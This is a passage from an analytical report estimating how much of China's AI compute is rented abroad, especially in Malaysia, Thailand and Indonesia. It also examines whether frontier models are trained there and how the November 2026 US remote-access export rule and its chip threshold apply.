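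Counting physical chips would change the foreign share much more. ChinaTalk's figures imply that China has about 4.4 million Chinese-made and legally imported chips, most of them weak by current standards. A million H100e abroad might be a million older chips or about 400,000 Blackwell chips, each of which ChinaTalk treats as 2.5 H100s. The foreign share of physical chips would therefore be 8 to 18 per cent, depending on the mix. Chinese companies go abroad for the strongest chips, so a chip count understates the computing they have there.

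Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 per cent of live data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, measured in megawatts of electrical power, is linked to China, based on known owners and tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63 per cent. IFP's figure is also 32 per cent, but this is a coincidence, as IFP's is a share of China's computing rather than of Southeast Asia's data centres. Chinese customers could use a third of a country's data centres even if that country held only a tiny part of China's AI compute.

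Megawatts also include a lot of work unrelated to AI. The 18 megawatts that DayOne leased to Speedmatrix could run about 12,000 H100s, at roughly 1.5 kilowatts each including their share of the server and cooling. The same capacity could run about 9,000 Blackwell chips, at nearer 2 kilowatts each, and these would provide 22,500 H100e. If it ran ordinary web servers, it would provide almost no AI computing.

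Estimates for China face the same difficulty. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) tracked more than 1,000 facilities in China for the research firm SemiAnalysis, with a total capacity of over 24,000 megawatts. They note that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. Even IFP's 3.6 million H100 equivalents would need only about 5,400 megawatts if they were all H100s. Chinese chips need more power for the same work, but much of the 24,000 megawatts must still be for something other than AI.

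A New York Times analysis from December 2026, as Faisal summarises it, found that companies with partial Chinese ownership or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of 85 large data centres in the same four countries. That is 34 per cent, close to Garcia Herrero's base case, and the two analyses probably share some evidence. The figure is a share of buildings, so a 10-megawatt data centre counts as much as a 200-megawatt one. The analysis also classifies data centres by the company that built them, and the same company may have Chinese customers in one building and American customers in another.

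Chinese officials measure computing in exaflops. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports an official total of 788 exaflops for June 2025. An H100 performs about a thousandth of an exaflop at the same precision, so this is about 800,000 H100e. A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to a government speech that gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, or 1.6 million H100e if the precision is the same. That would be close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for computing inside China. It would also mean the official total doubled in six months, so perhaps the two official figures cover different things.

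| Who made the estimate | When | Unit | Result | A share of what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, through Garcia Herrero | 2026 | H100e | 23%, possibly 32% in 2027 | All AI compute available to China |
| ChinaTalk | By May 2026 | H100e | 36% (calculated from its totals) | All AI compute available to China |
| King | May 2026 | H100e | 670,000 to 9 million | No share; an amount abroad |
| Garcia Herrero | November 2026 | Megawatts | 32%, at most 63% | Data centre capacity in four countries |
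| The New York Times, through Faisal | December 2026 | Buildings | At least 29 of 85 (34%) | Large data centres in four countries |

Only IFP and ChinaTalk give figures for the share of Chinese AI computing that is abroad. RAND, an American research organisation, puts the American lead over China in clusters of high-performance chips at up to tenfold. Tao quotes this figure, and it sometimes appears beside the other estimates, but it compares two countries and does not show where Chinese companies' computing is.

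### Where the computing is

According to Garcia Herrero, two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand is in Southeast Asia. Combining this with IFP's 23 per cent gives a rough division:

- Southeast Asia: two-thirds of 23 per cent, or about 15 per cent of all AI compute available to China
- everywhere else abroad: one-third of 23 per cent, or about 8 per cent
- China: the remaining 77 per cent

ChinaTalk's 36 per cent would give 24 per cent in Southeast Asia and 12 per cent elsewhere. Both calculations assume that demand for rentals is split between regions as computing power is. Garcia Herrero does not say what unit the two-thirds is measured in, so the results are only approximate.

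There is more evidence of Chinese use in Malaysia than in any other host country. Garcia Herrero links more than 45 per cent of Malaysia's live data-centre capacity to China. Johor, the main hub, has the Oracle cluster for ByteDance that dominates ChinaTalk's estimate. The 36,000 Blackwell chips that ByteDance planned to use through Aolani would add 90,000 H100 equivalents, nearly a tenth of ChinaTalk's figure for all remote access.

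Official figures for Malaysia can be misleading. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa 2026) reports that Malaysia has 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, but SemiAnalysis expects the whole Asia-Pacific region outside China to have about 15,000 megawatts by the end of 2026. Most of the Malaysian figure must therefore be electricity that operators have arranged for the future. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators sign for large amounts of power early to fix the price, with half of it reserved for Chinese clients. The former manager also said that up to half of the capacity signed for in the region "may not happen" because of the new US rules. This is one unnamed person's opinion, but it is a good reason not to count signed capacity as computing.

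People in the industry told Mustaffa that some of Malaysia's existing data-centre capacity supports social media and online shopping rather than AI. The United States was the largest foreign investor in Malaysia in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit across all industries. China and Singapore followed with around 38 billion each.

Singapore's importance is clearer from billing records than from its data centres. According to Faisal, sales billed to Singapore grew more than tenfold between 2023 and 2025, and by the summer of 2025 they made up nearly a quarter of Nvidia's quarterly revenue. The servers may go somewhere else, as Megaspeed's went to Malaysia. If Garcia Herrero's regional average is 32 per cent and Malaysia and Thailand are both above 45, then Singapore and Indonesia together must be below 32.

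Indonesia has some of the best-documented deals, but they are small. INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwell chips in Jakarta equal about 5,800 H100e, or around 0.5% of ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese AI computing abroad. Tencent is reportedly due to get access to 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a later version of Blackwell, in Indonesia through the British cloud company Nscale. That number comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report and labels the story a rumour because it relies on unnamed sources.

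According to the summary, Nscale's leases to Chinese customers total about $3 billion. Tencent's contract with its Japanese supplier works out at $80,000 a chip. At that price, $3 billion would cover 37,500 chips, about six times the number in Indonesia. Nscale's contracts may have quite different terms, but the gap is large enough to suggest that it also rents chips to Chinese companies elsewhere.

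Thailand is almost the reverse of Indonesia. Garcia Herrero links more than 45 per cent of Thailand's data-centre capacity to China, but there are few public reports of particular AI clusters there. The main one is an accusation that Moonshot used chips in Thailand, with no figure for how many. Chinese companies may have a lot of unreported AI compute in the country, or they may use the data centres mostly for ordinary cloud services.

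Outside Southeast Asia, Japan has the largest known deal. Tencent's contract covers 15,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 37,500 H100s, which is more than the two Indonesian deals combined. The Japanese supplier could keep the chips outside Japan, but Garcia Herrero mentions that deals in Japan are already under review. Garcia Herrero says only that the new US rules might apply to ByteDance's data centres in Finland. Those data centres may just run TikTok.

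Brazil comes up because the United States now requires licences for advanced chips going there, as it does for the four Southeast Asian countries, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The requirement reflects American concern about Brazil, not a measurement of Chinese use. SemiAnalysis puts all of Latin America at only about 2,000 megawatts, so Chinese use in Brazil is probably small now. Neither Garcia Herrero nor ChinaTalk gives a separate figure for the Gulf states, and large data centre projects there are not by themselves evidence of Chinese customers.

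Some of the computing "abroad" may be in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (May 2026) says Chinese companies could legally rent from data centres there as well as in third countries. It thinks this probably happens but finds much less information about it. ChinaTalk included American sites in its simulation. The US government would hardly need force against a data centre on its own territory, so the relevant figure is the amount in third countries, which is smaller than the foreign total if some of that total is in the United States.

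The four deals with public chip counts are INF Tech's, ByteDance's with Aolani, and Tencent's two with its Japanese and British suppliers. Together they cover about 59,000 Blackwell chips, including some that the suppliers had only planned to install. That is around 148,000 H100 equivalents, or a seventh of the million that ChinaTalk estimates. Most of ChinaTalk's estimate therefore depends on clusters whose size analysts have had to infer.

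### Why tenants are hard to identify

A large data centre is difficult to hide because it stays in place for decades and its owner needs land, planning permission, a loan and a grid connection, all of which leave records. But tenants can move in or out without changing anything visible from outside. Since most Southeast Asian capacity is colocation, knowing who owns a data centre usually reveals little about who uses the machines.

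Garcia Herrero's estimate ranges from 32 to 63 per cent because the tenants of nearly a third of the total capacity are unknown. The true share may be higher than 63 per cent, since an American or Indonesian tenant can rent its chips to a Chinese company, as Oracle does with ByteDance and Indosat with INF Tech. An analyst who checks only the name on the lease could record both as having no link to China. There are also errors that inflate the estimate, since a Chinese-owned building may have mostly foreign customers.

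Analysts can combine several kinds of record, and each leaves a different part of the question open.

| Record | What analysts can learn from it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Company filings and loan documents | Who owns the building or servers, who lent the money, sometimes the main customers | What unlisted companies rent and what they use it for |
| Trade data | The value of servers entering and leaving a country | Where they go after customs, and who uses them |
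| Supplier and purchase records | The buyer, the model and the number of chips | Deals outside the set of records, and sometimes whether delivery took place |
| Satellite images | Whether a building exists, how large it is and roughly how much power it could use | Which chips are inside and whose work they do |

Company filings are most useful for estimating chip sales and are a poor source on rentals. ChinaTalk is most confident in its estimate of legal imports because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. But Everlyn and colleagues note that the largest data centre tenant in China files no annual report with US regulators, and that several of the biggest landlords have never been listed on a stock exchange. Data on who owns chips also don't fully show who uses them, because most of the largest owners are cloud companies that rent out part of what they have, as Epoch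 AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* points out.

Trade data are better at showing whether chips have been shipped on to another country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. An analyst who saw those servers arrive in Malaysia but missed their departure would count them as computing abroad when they were in China, overstating the foreign share.

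Customs records also allow a rough check on the total. Epoch AI uses them, together with data on Chinese production, to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China and 18 per cent elsewhere. Ten per cent of the 20 million H100e that King started from would put about 2 million in China. That is much closer to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million than to IFP's 3.6 million, though IFP's figure is more recent.

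It also gives 3.6 million H100e outside both countries. If most of the million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate are in that group, Chinese companies are using more than a quarter of that compute. That share is high but possible if Malaysia and its neighbours bought many of their chips to serve Chinese customers. The top of ChinaTalk's range, 1.8 million, is harder to believe, because Chinese customers would then be using about half of the 3.6 million. It would be more plausible if a larger share of the compute they use were inside the United States.

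Purchase records, when available, are the most precise evidence. The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes how nearly 400 servers with restricted Nvidia chips reached companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province. At the usual eight chips per server, that is around 3,200 chips. Satellite images and customs totals could not have linked those machines to particular buyers. But the records cover only one network of firms, so they can't be used to estimate how many similar networks exist.

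Analysts can use satellite images to correct claims about construction, for instance when an operator has announced a large campus but built only one hall. They can also estimate the most electricity a finished building could use from its size and equipment, and from that the most chips it could run. But the images may not show who is using a building or for what, because a hall training a Chinese language model can look the same as one storing a bank's records.

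Cloud providers know which accounts are using which machines, which none of these records show. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what percentage of their computing serves firms headquartered in China, and none would say. As far as King knows, providers do not give the US government this figure either.

New US reporting requirements may fill part of this gap, and Nvidia's planned location software should show where a chip is, but neither will necessarily identify the real customer. A tenant list for the Johor data centre would have shown Speedmatrix, not its reported customer, Alibaba.

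## Are China's most advanced models trained abroad?

Chinese companies have trained some of their leading models at least partly on chips abroad, and others apparently in China. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models, Qwen and Doubao, in Southeast Asian data centres, while DeepSeek still trained in China.

The newspaper relied on unnamed people with direct knowledge of the situation, according to Techzine, a technology news site. More training had moved abroad since April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20 chip, and Chinese data centres could not keep up with demand for training capacity. DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the US bans.

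Summaries of the report leave unclear how much of the training happened abroad and which chips were used. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* says that the companies did at least part of the training abroad, so much of it may still have happened in China. It also suggests that they could use H100s there, whereas Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) names the H20. The H20 is much slower, so a cluster of them would be far less useful for training a frontier model.

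### Four uses of foreign chips

A rented chip in Malaysia could be training a new model, improving an existing one, answering users' questions or choosing videos for TikTok. A government trying to slow China's progress in frontier AI would care much more about some of these uses than others.

Pretraining, or training a new model from scratch, needs thousands of closely linked chips for weeks or months. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the language model's developers used 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 21.9 days, or about 3.2 million chip-hours. Losing a cluster mid-run would delay a company's next generation of models.

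Further training improves an existing model. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts many tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to good results. Beam's developers used about 10,500 chips for this over about four weeks. That is some 7 million chip-hours, more than twice the total for pretraining. For every chip that adjusted the model's weights, four or five others ran the model to produce attempts. Further training can therefore matter as much to frontier progress as pretraining, but most of the computing may be inference (running the model), which is easier to divide among several sites.

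Extending a model's training can also be a small job. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) records using about 53,000 Nvidia H200 chip-hours to adapt a model to Indian languages this way. INF Tech's 2,304 chips in Jakarta could do that in about a day.

Inference for users brings in revenue and makes a model useful, but stopping it would leave the company's most advanced model intact. The loss would slow frontier work mainly by reducing income or forcing the company to move chips from training to serving users. Recommendation systems, which choose the next video or advertisement a person sees, contribute even less to frontier models, and the November 2026 rule partly exempts them.

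However, a company can often change what its chips do. A cluster that serves chatbot users this month could train a model next month if the chips and the links between them are fast enough. How a company uses its chips now is therefore only a rough guide to how it could use them in a crisis.

### Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent

The strongest evidence comes from Tencent itself. In November 2026 its president, Martin Lau, said that the new US rule would affect the training of Hunyuan, Tencent's language model, and that the next version would take longer. Inference was unaffected for the time being, according to *小微日活3000万*, an account of the earnings call (卫夕指北, 2026). *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) also reports the delay.

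Companies are usually reluctant to tell shareholders that a product will be late, which makes the statement more credible. The contrast between training and inference also suggests that Tencent relies on foreign chips more for training. But Tencent might face a delay whether it lost a third of its training capacity or nearly all of it, so the statement does not show how much of Hunyuan's training happens abroad.

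Tencent agreed to use 15,000 Blackwell chips through its Japanese supplier. That would be enough for a large training run, since Beam's developers pretrained their model on fewer than half as many chips of the same generation.

The newest evidence suggests that ByteDance planned to use its 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia both for AI research and development outside China and for its growing number of customers abroad. This evidence comes from The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and has large AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. It had been renting H100 servers in Malaysia from the same supplier since February 2025, and was discussing using more than 7,000 Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

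ByteDance has foreign users to serve, so it would have a reason to put computing in Malaysia even if it trained every model in China. It has another reason at home, where regulators have stopped it from using Nvidia chips in new data centres, according to The Standard's *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips The Information reports*. If that report is right, ByteDance must train on Chinese chips, on the Nvidia chips in its older data centres, or abroad.

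The evidence that Alibaba trains Qwen abroad still comes from anonymous sources. Its subsidiary's contracts with Megaspeed make the claim more plausible but do not show what the chips were used for.

Alibaba also has a large foreign cloud business, which could account for some of its computing abroad. In September 2026 it announced its first cloud regions in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands, and expansions in Malaysia and several other countries. Chen Jing, an analyst quoted in *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand* (Ma, 2026), says that Chinese cloud companies used to serve mainly Chinese businesses overseas and now compete for local customers too. Some of the servers that Alibaba runs in Johor may therefore be used by Malaysian companies, such as banks.

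### Moonshot and DeepSeek

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most important case because it came close to the best American models. Moonshot trained it on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips supplied by Alibaba, according to The Next Web's summary of a Bloomberg report. Several anonymous sources said the chips were H200s. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the arrangement.

The location of the cluster is unclear. Alibaba could have provided it from a data centre in China or from one abroad, since Chinese cloud companies have also rented restricted chips overseas from foreign owners and leased that capacity to customers in China. If the cluster was abroad, Moonshot's training would have run in another country even though its contract was with a Chinese company.

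Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of training its models on a cluster of GB300 chips in Thailand. Kratsios is a named source, but he represents a government that was trying to restrict Moonshot. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House's account of how Moonshot built K3. An anonymous person familiar with Moonshot confirmed to Bloomberg that the company could get Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, but did not make clear whether it rented or bought them.

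The size of the Alibaba cluster gives a rough idea of how much computing a company needs to train a model near the frontier. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so the cluster's 20,000 H200s are about 20,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), or 8,000 Blackwell chips at ChinaTalk's conversion rate. INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta is more than a quarter of that size. If Moonshot trained K3 on all 20,000 chips and no others, the same run in Jakarta would take about three and a half times as long. Tan's judgement that INF Tech's cluster is orders of magnitude too small to train a new frontier model therefore looks too strong, unless much of K3's training ran on the Thai chips.

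By November 2026 Moonshot was also looking for computing in Europe. It was talking to at least one data centre about clusters of 8,000 or more chips, mainly for inference, although it had asked about training too. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* attributes this to CNBC. Moonshot clearly needed more computing for inference, because so many new users had joined after K3's launch that it had to suspend subscriptions. But 8,000 Blackwell chips would have roughly the same computing power as the cluster on which it reportedly trained K3.

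Moonshot may also use Blackwell chips inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing documents that Bloomberg saw, according to which Moonshot agreed in August 2026 to rent 32 servers in the western city of Qingyang for $64.8 million. Moonshot says the documents are inaccurate and that it has no relationship with the servers' owner. At eight chips per server, the deal would cover only 256 chips, and the price is about four and a half times the usual American rate. If the documents are genuine, Moonshot was willing to pay far more for chips in China than it might have paid abroad, possibly because it had work it could not or did not want to send out of the country.

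DeepSeek apparently used foreign data centres as a source of chips and trained its models in China. In late 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was training on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips that had first been in Southeast Asian data centres. The Information also reported that DeepSeek had decided earlier that year to train some of its models on Huawei chips. These accounts are consistent with the Financial Times's report that DeepSeek trained in China, but they date from 2025 and may not describe its current models.

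Meituan, a Chinese delivery company outside this group, provides stronger evidence that large-scale training is possible without foreign sites. In June 2026 it released LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, and said it had trained the model entirely on Chinese-made chips, according to Fortune (2026). The claim is Meituan's own, and the company has an interest in showing that it can manage without American hardware. The number of weights also does not guarantee the model's quality.

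Technical reports rarely establish where a company trained its model, because developers tend to describe their chips more precisely than their locations. For instance, Beam's developers give the number of chips for each stage, but describe the machines on which the model practised tasks as spanning "two clouds, and four regions".

### What Chinese data rules keep at home

Private data cannot leave China, according to Tom's Hardware's account of the Financial Times report. A company that wants to train on Chinese users' data must therefore do so in China, even if it trained the original model abroad.

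China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 allows companies to send personal data abroad under certain conditions, which for large transfers include a government security assessment. In practice, a company with hundreds of millions of users would need official permission to send their conversations to Malaysia, and it could avoid this requirement by processing them in China.

These rules have much less effect on pretraining, for which developers mostly use public web pages, books and computer code. The engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur could take 80 terabytes of training data out of China, apparently without breaking any law. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming doesn't need private data either, because a computer can check the answers. A company can therefore do most of the work of building a frontier model abroad, then adapt it to Chinese users in China.

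Inference for people in China is also more likely to stay in China, since their questions may contain private information. The same applies to recommendation systems, which learn from what each person watches. ByteDance has reason to serve foreign users from data centres outside China, since nearby ones are faster and the users' governments may not want their data to go to China.

The available hardware encourages the same division. In *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026), the Chinese business magazine Caijing reports data centre professionals as saying that many AI companies now "train outside, infer inside". They do the demanding work of training in foreign data centres and leave inference, which can use weaker chips, in China. The professionals are anonymous, but Wojtaszek, the GDS director, has described much the same practice on the record.

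Companies can quickly move a model trained abroad onto computing systems in China. Huawei's and Alibaba's systems supported Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot released its weights, according to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support* (2026). So even if Moonshot trained K3 partly in Thailand, users in China did not need the chips there to run it.

The division is only a tendency, since Moonshot has also looked for inference capacity in Europe. It was also negotiating with Microsoft, Google and Amazon about offering K3 on their clouds, according to a news item on Euronext. Under such a deal, the American companies would run K3 for their own customers, and the chips they used would not add to the computing available for Chinese research.

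### What a company would lose with a foreign site

Training also depends on people, code, data, saved copies of the model and the results of earlier experiments. The company in the Kuala Lumpur case prepared its data and program in China, and its engineers took the finished model back. If other companies work similarly, most of what they need to repeat or continue a run is already in China.

| Part of the effort | Where it normally is | What the company would lose with the foreign site |
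|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly in China, working by remote access | Little, because they can work on another cluster |
| Code | In China, with a copy on the rented servers | The copy, and some time if the replacement chips need different code |
| Training data | In China, with a copy at the site | The copy, and the time needed to move the data again |
| Checkpoints | At the site, and in China if the company sends them back | All training since the last checkpoint it sent |
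| Experimental results | In China, as measurements and notes that engineers receive during the work | Usually only the most recent results |

Checkpoints are the main thing a careless company could lose. If it had not sent any home, it could lose months of training.

Developers already prepare for interruptions because chips often fail during long runs. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), developers training a model on 2,048 Blackwell chips kept spare machines ready and set an alarm to go off if no training step finished for three minutes. Beam's developers used arrangements of five different sizes for the chips that adjusted the model's weights, switching between them without losing progress. A company that lost a site could therefore continue on a smaller cluster if it had a recent checkpoint.

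A company that loses access to a foreign data centre during training would still need chips to finish, even if it had saved its progress. Suppose the site stops working halfway through a three-month run on 20,000 chips, and the company sent a checkpoint home the day before. It has lost one day's training, but if it has only 5,000 similar chips elsewhere, the remaining six and a half weeks of work will take about six months. Moving to Chinese chips could take longer still, because their software is less mature and the engineers may have to rewrite parts of the program.

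Shutting down the cluster after the training run would not have taken away the knowledge Moonshot used to build K3, wherever that knowledge came from. K3 followed months of work on the model's design and training methods, some of which Moonshot's chief executive, Zhilin Yang, had already described at an Nvidia conference in California in March 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026). Moonshot credits its own design changes for K3's performance. US officials say that it also copied abilities from an American model by training on that model's answers.

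ByteDance has more to lose abroad than a company that only rents servers, because some of its researchers work there. Any company that loses computing time will learn more slowly, because it has to run fewer experiments or wait longer for the results. Published figures can understate how much this matters, since they often cover only the runs that led to the final model. The Indian model's 53,000 chip-hours, for example, leave out tests, discarded runs and experiments with alternative designs.

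### How much frontier work depends on foreign chips

The foreign share of all Chinese computing is a poor guide to how much frontier training happens abroad. Five companies each training a model on 20,000 H100e at the same time would need 100,000 H100e, which is about a tenth of the computing that Chinese companies use abroad and 2 to 4 per cent of all the computing available to them. Chinese companies could therefore do all of their largest training runs abroad, or none of them, whether the foreign share is 23 or 36 per cent.

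Chinese companies go abroad because they lack suitable chips at home, even though China has plenty of computing in total. Experts told Caijing that China had enough low-end and mid-range capacity but too few high-end chips for training very large models. On average, data centres in China had filled only 71.4 per cent of their rack space by the end of June 2026. Renting the empty space wouldn't be enough to make up for the shortage, because a company would still have to find chips to put there.

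The shortage may be easing. China approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in January 2026, according to The Decoder. That would be enough for 20 clusters the size of K3's. But many of the chips had probably not arrived by July, when The Star's *Why China is finally letting AI firms buy the Nvidia H200* (2026) described the purchases as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". Also in July, the Chinese computer maker Sugon opened a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips. A cluster that size could support very large training runs if its chips and software work well together, which is harder than installing the chips.

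Tencent's expected delay shows that foreign chips can affect the timing of a leading Chinese model. DeepSeek and Meituan have apparently trained large models without using foreign sites. Chinese companies would probably develop frontier models more slowly if they lost their computing abroad, but those with enough good chips at home could continue.

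## Can the United States or the host countries cut off this computing without force?

The United States can stop most new American chips from going to data centres that serve Chinese companies, because suppliers need its permission to ship them. Chips already running in Malaysia or Thailand are harder to cut off, because a Chinese tenant loses access only if the server owner closes its account, the building operator ends a lease or the host government intervenes. The November 2026 rule gives owners and operators a strong reason to act, since those that keep serving Chinese companies without a licence could lose access to new chips.

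### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS filed the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies even though the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027, as Morrison Foerster notes. BIS gave its purpose in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026): to keep companies from getting round existing chip restrictions by working remotely through third countries. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.)

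The main provision of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), covers chips for data centres that will give a Chinese company a large amount of computing power. Anyone who knows that chips will have this use needs a licence to export them, re-export them from one foreign country to another or transfer them within a country. The data centres can be anywhere in the world, although the summary of Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) limits them to countries under a US arms embargo. A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so the rule treats Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore as Chinese.

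In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when someone deliberately avoids finding out. The rule also requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

BIS still regulates the chips, not the rental itself. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) observes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows but does not entirely reverse the agency's old position on cloud computing. But US export law counts a change in an item's use or user as a transfer, even if the item stays where it is. A Malaysian operator that bought chips for local banks would therefore need a licence before renting a large number of them to Tencent. According to Morrison Foerster, the operator would need the licence even if it took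 no part in the original sale. Foreign-made servers are not exempt either, even if the American chips are only a small part of their value.

Data centres that were already providing such services before the rule came out have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This wording suggests that BIS's main sanction against an existing service is to withhold new chips from its operator. An operator that plans to expand would take the threat seriously, but one that already has all the chips it wants might not.

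The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems because BIS thinks they pose less of a threat to national security. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance. In 2026 Thailand approved a TikTok project worth 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion), according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026), and the exemption would cover any of the project's chips used only to recommend videos. But an inspector can't tell by looking at a rack of servers whether it is being used to recommend videos or to train a language model.

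A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable in these countries, and the US government can add others. Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. BIS's description does not extend this exemption to the provision about Chinese customers. Oracle, for example, could send chips to Johor for Malaysian customers without a licence, but it would apparently need one to keep running its cluster for ByteDance, except for any part used only to make recommendations.

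| Example | Does the rule require a licence? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company imports 1,000 H100s for Malaysian customers | Yes, because Malaysia is one of the five countries |
| An American cloud company sends 1,000 H100s to its own data centre in Malaysia for Malaysian customers | No, if the exporter files the reports |
| The American company later rents all 1,000 to a Chinese developer | Yes, because their use has changed |
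| A Japanese company imports 15,000 Blackwell chips to rent to Tencent | Yes, because of the customer |
| A Japanese company imports 100 Blackwell chips to rent to a Chinese start-up | No, because the amount is below the threshold |
| A Thai data centre has rented 5,000 H100s to a Chinese company since 2025 | Yes, within 90 days |

BIS will consider applications to serve Chinese companies case by case, so the rule's effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

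### A threshold of about 760 chips

A data centre provides a "significant" amount of computing if Chinese companies can use chips there with a combined TPP of more than 12 million, equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100s. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

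Fewer chips are needed to reach the threshold if they are newer. At ChinaTalk's rate of 2.5 H100s to one Blackwell chip, about 300 Blackwell chips are enough, or a little over four of the 72-chip racks that Indosat bought for its site in Jakarta. All the known deals are far above the threshold.

| Cluster | Approximate aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| INF Tech in Jakarta: 2,304 Blackwell chips | 91 million | 8 |
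| Moonshot's reported cluster for Kimi K3: 20,000 H200s | 316 million | 26 |
| Tencent through its Japanese supplier: 15,000 Blackwell chips | 590 million | 49 |
| ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani: 36,000 Blackwell chips | 1.4 billion | 119 |

A company that stayed below the threshold could not train a frontier model in a useful time. If K3 took three months on 20,000 chips, it would take more than six and a half years on 760. The company could still run smaller jobs. The developers who adapted a model to Indian languages used about 53,000 chip-hours, which 760 similar chips could provide in three days.

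A company could try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of several buildings, so the rule adds up the computing in "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. The rule counts unlinked sites separately. These are of little use for training a large model but could handle inference. If every site stayed just below the threshold, Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 of them to keep the million H100 equivalents they are thought to use abroad, but the New York Times counted 85 large data centres in the four main host countries.

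It is less clear how BIS will treat a building with several small Chinese customers. Its summary refers to access by "an entity", and Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If the threshold applies to each customer separately, ten unrelated start-ups could rent 700 H100s each in one building without a licence. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power, so the final version may differ.

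### What happened in the first three weeks

Lenders had begun to pull back before BIS published anything. Teoh (2026) reported on 13 November, in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, that bankers said about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled. The bankers expected delays of up to six months, until Washington made its intentions clear. YTL Power, whose parent group reportedly owns the Johor data centre where Speedmatrix ran chips for Alibaba, lost an eighth of its market value that week.

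On 23 November BIS put seven companies on the Entity List, the US list of organisations to which suppliers may not send controlled goods without a licence. The seven are the intermediary Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, four subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand, and Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary that had helped to finance Megaspeed's equipment (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026). The listing covers every item subject to US export rules, and BIS will refuse licence applications by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, according to *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which quotes the decision.

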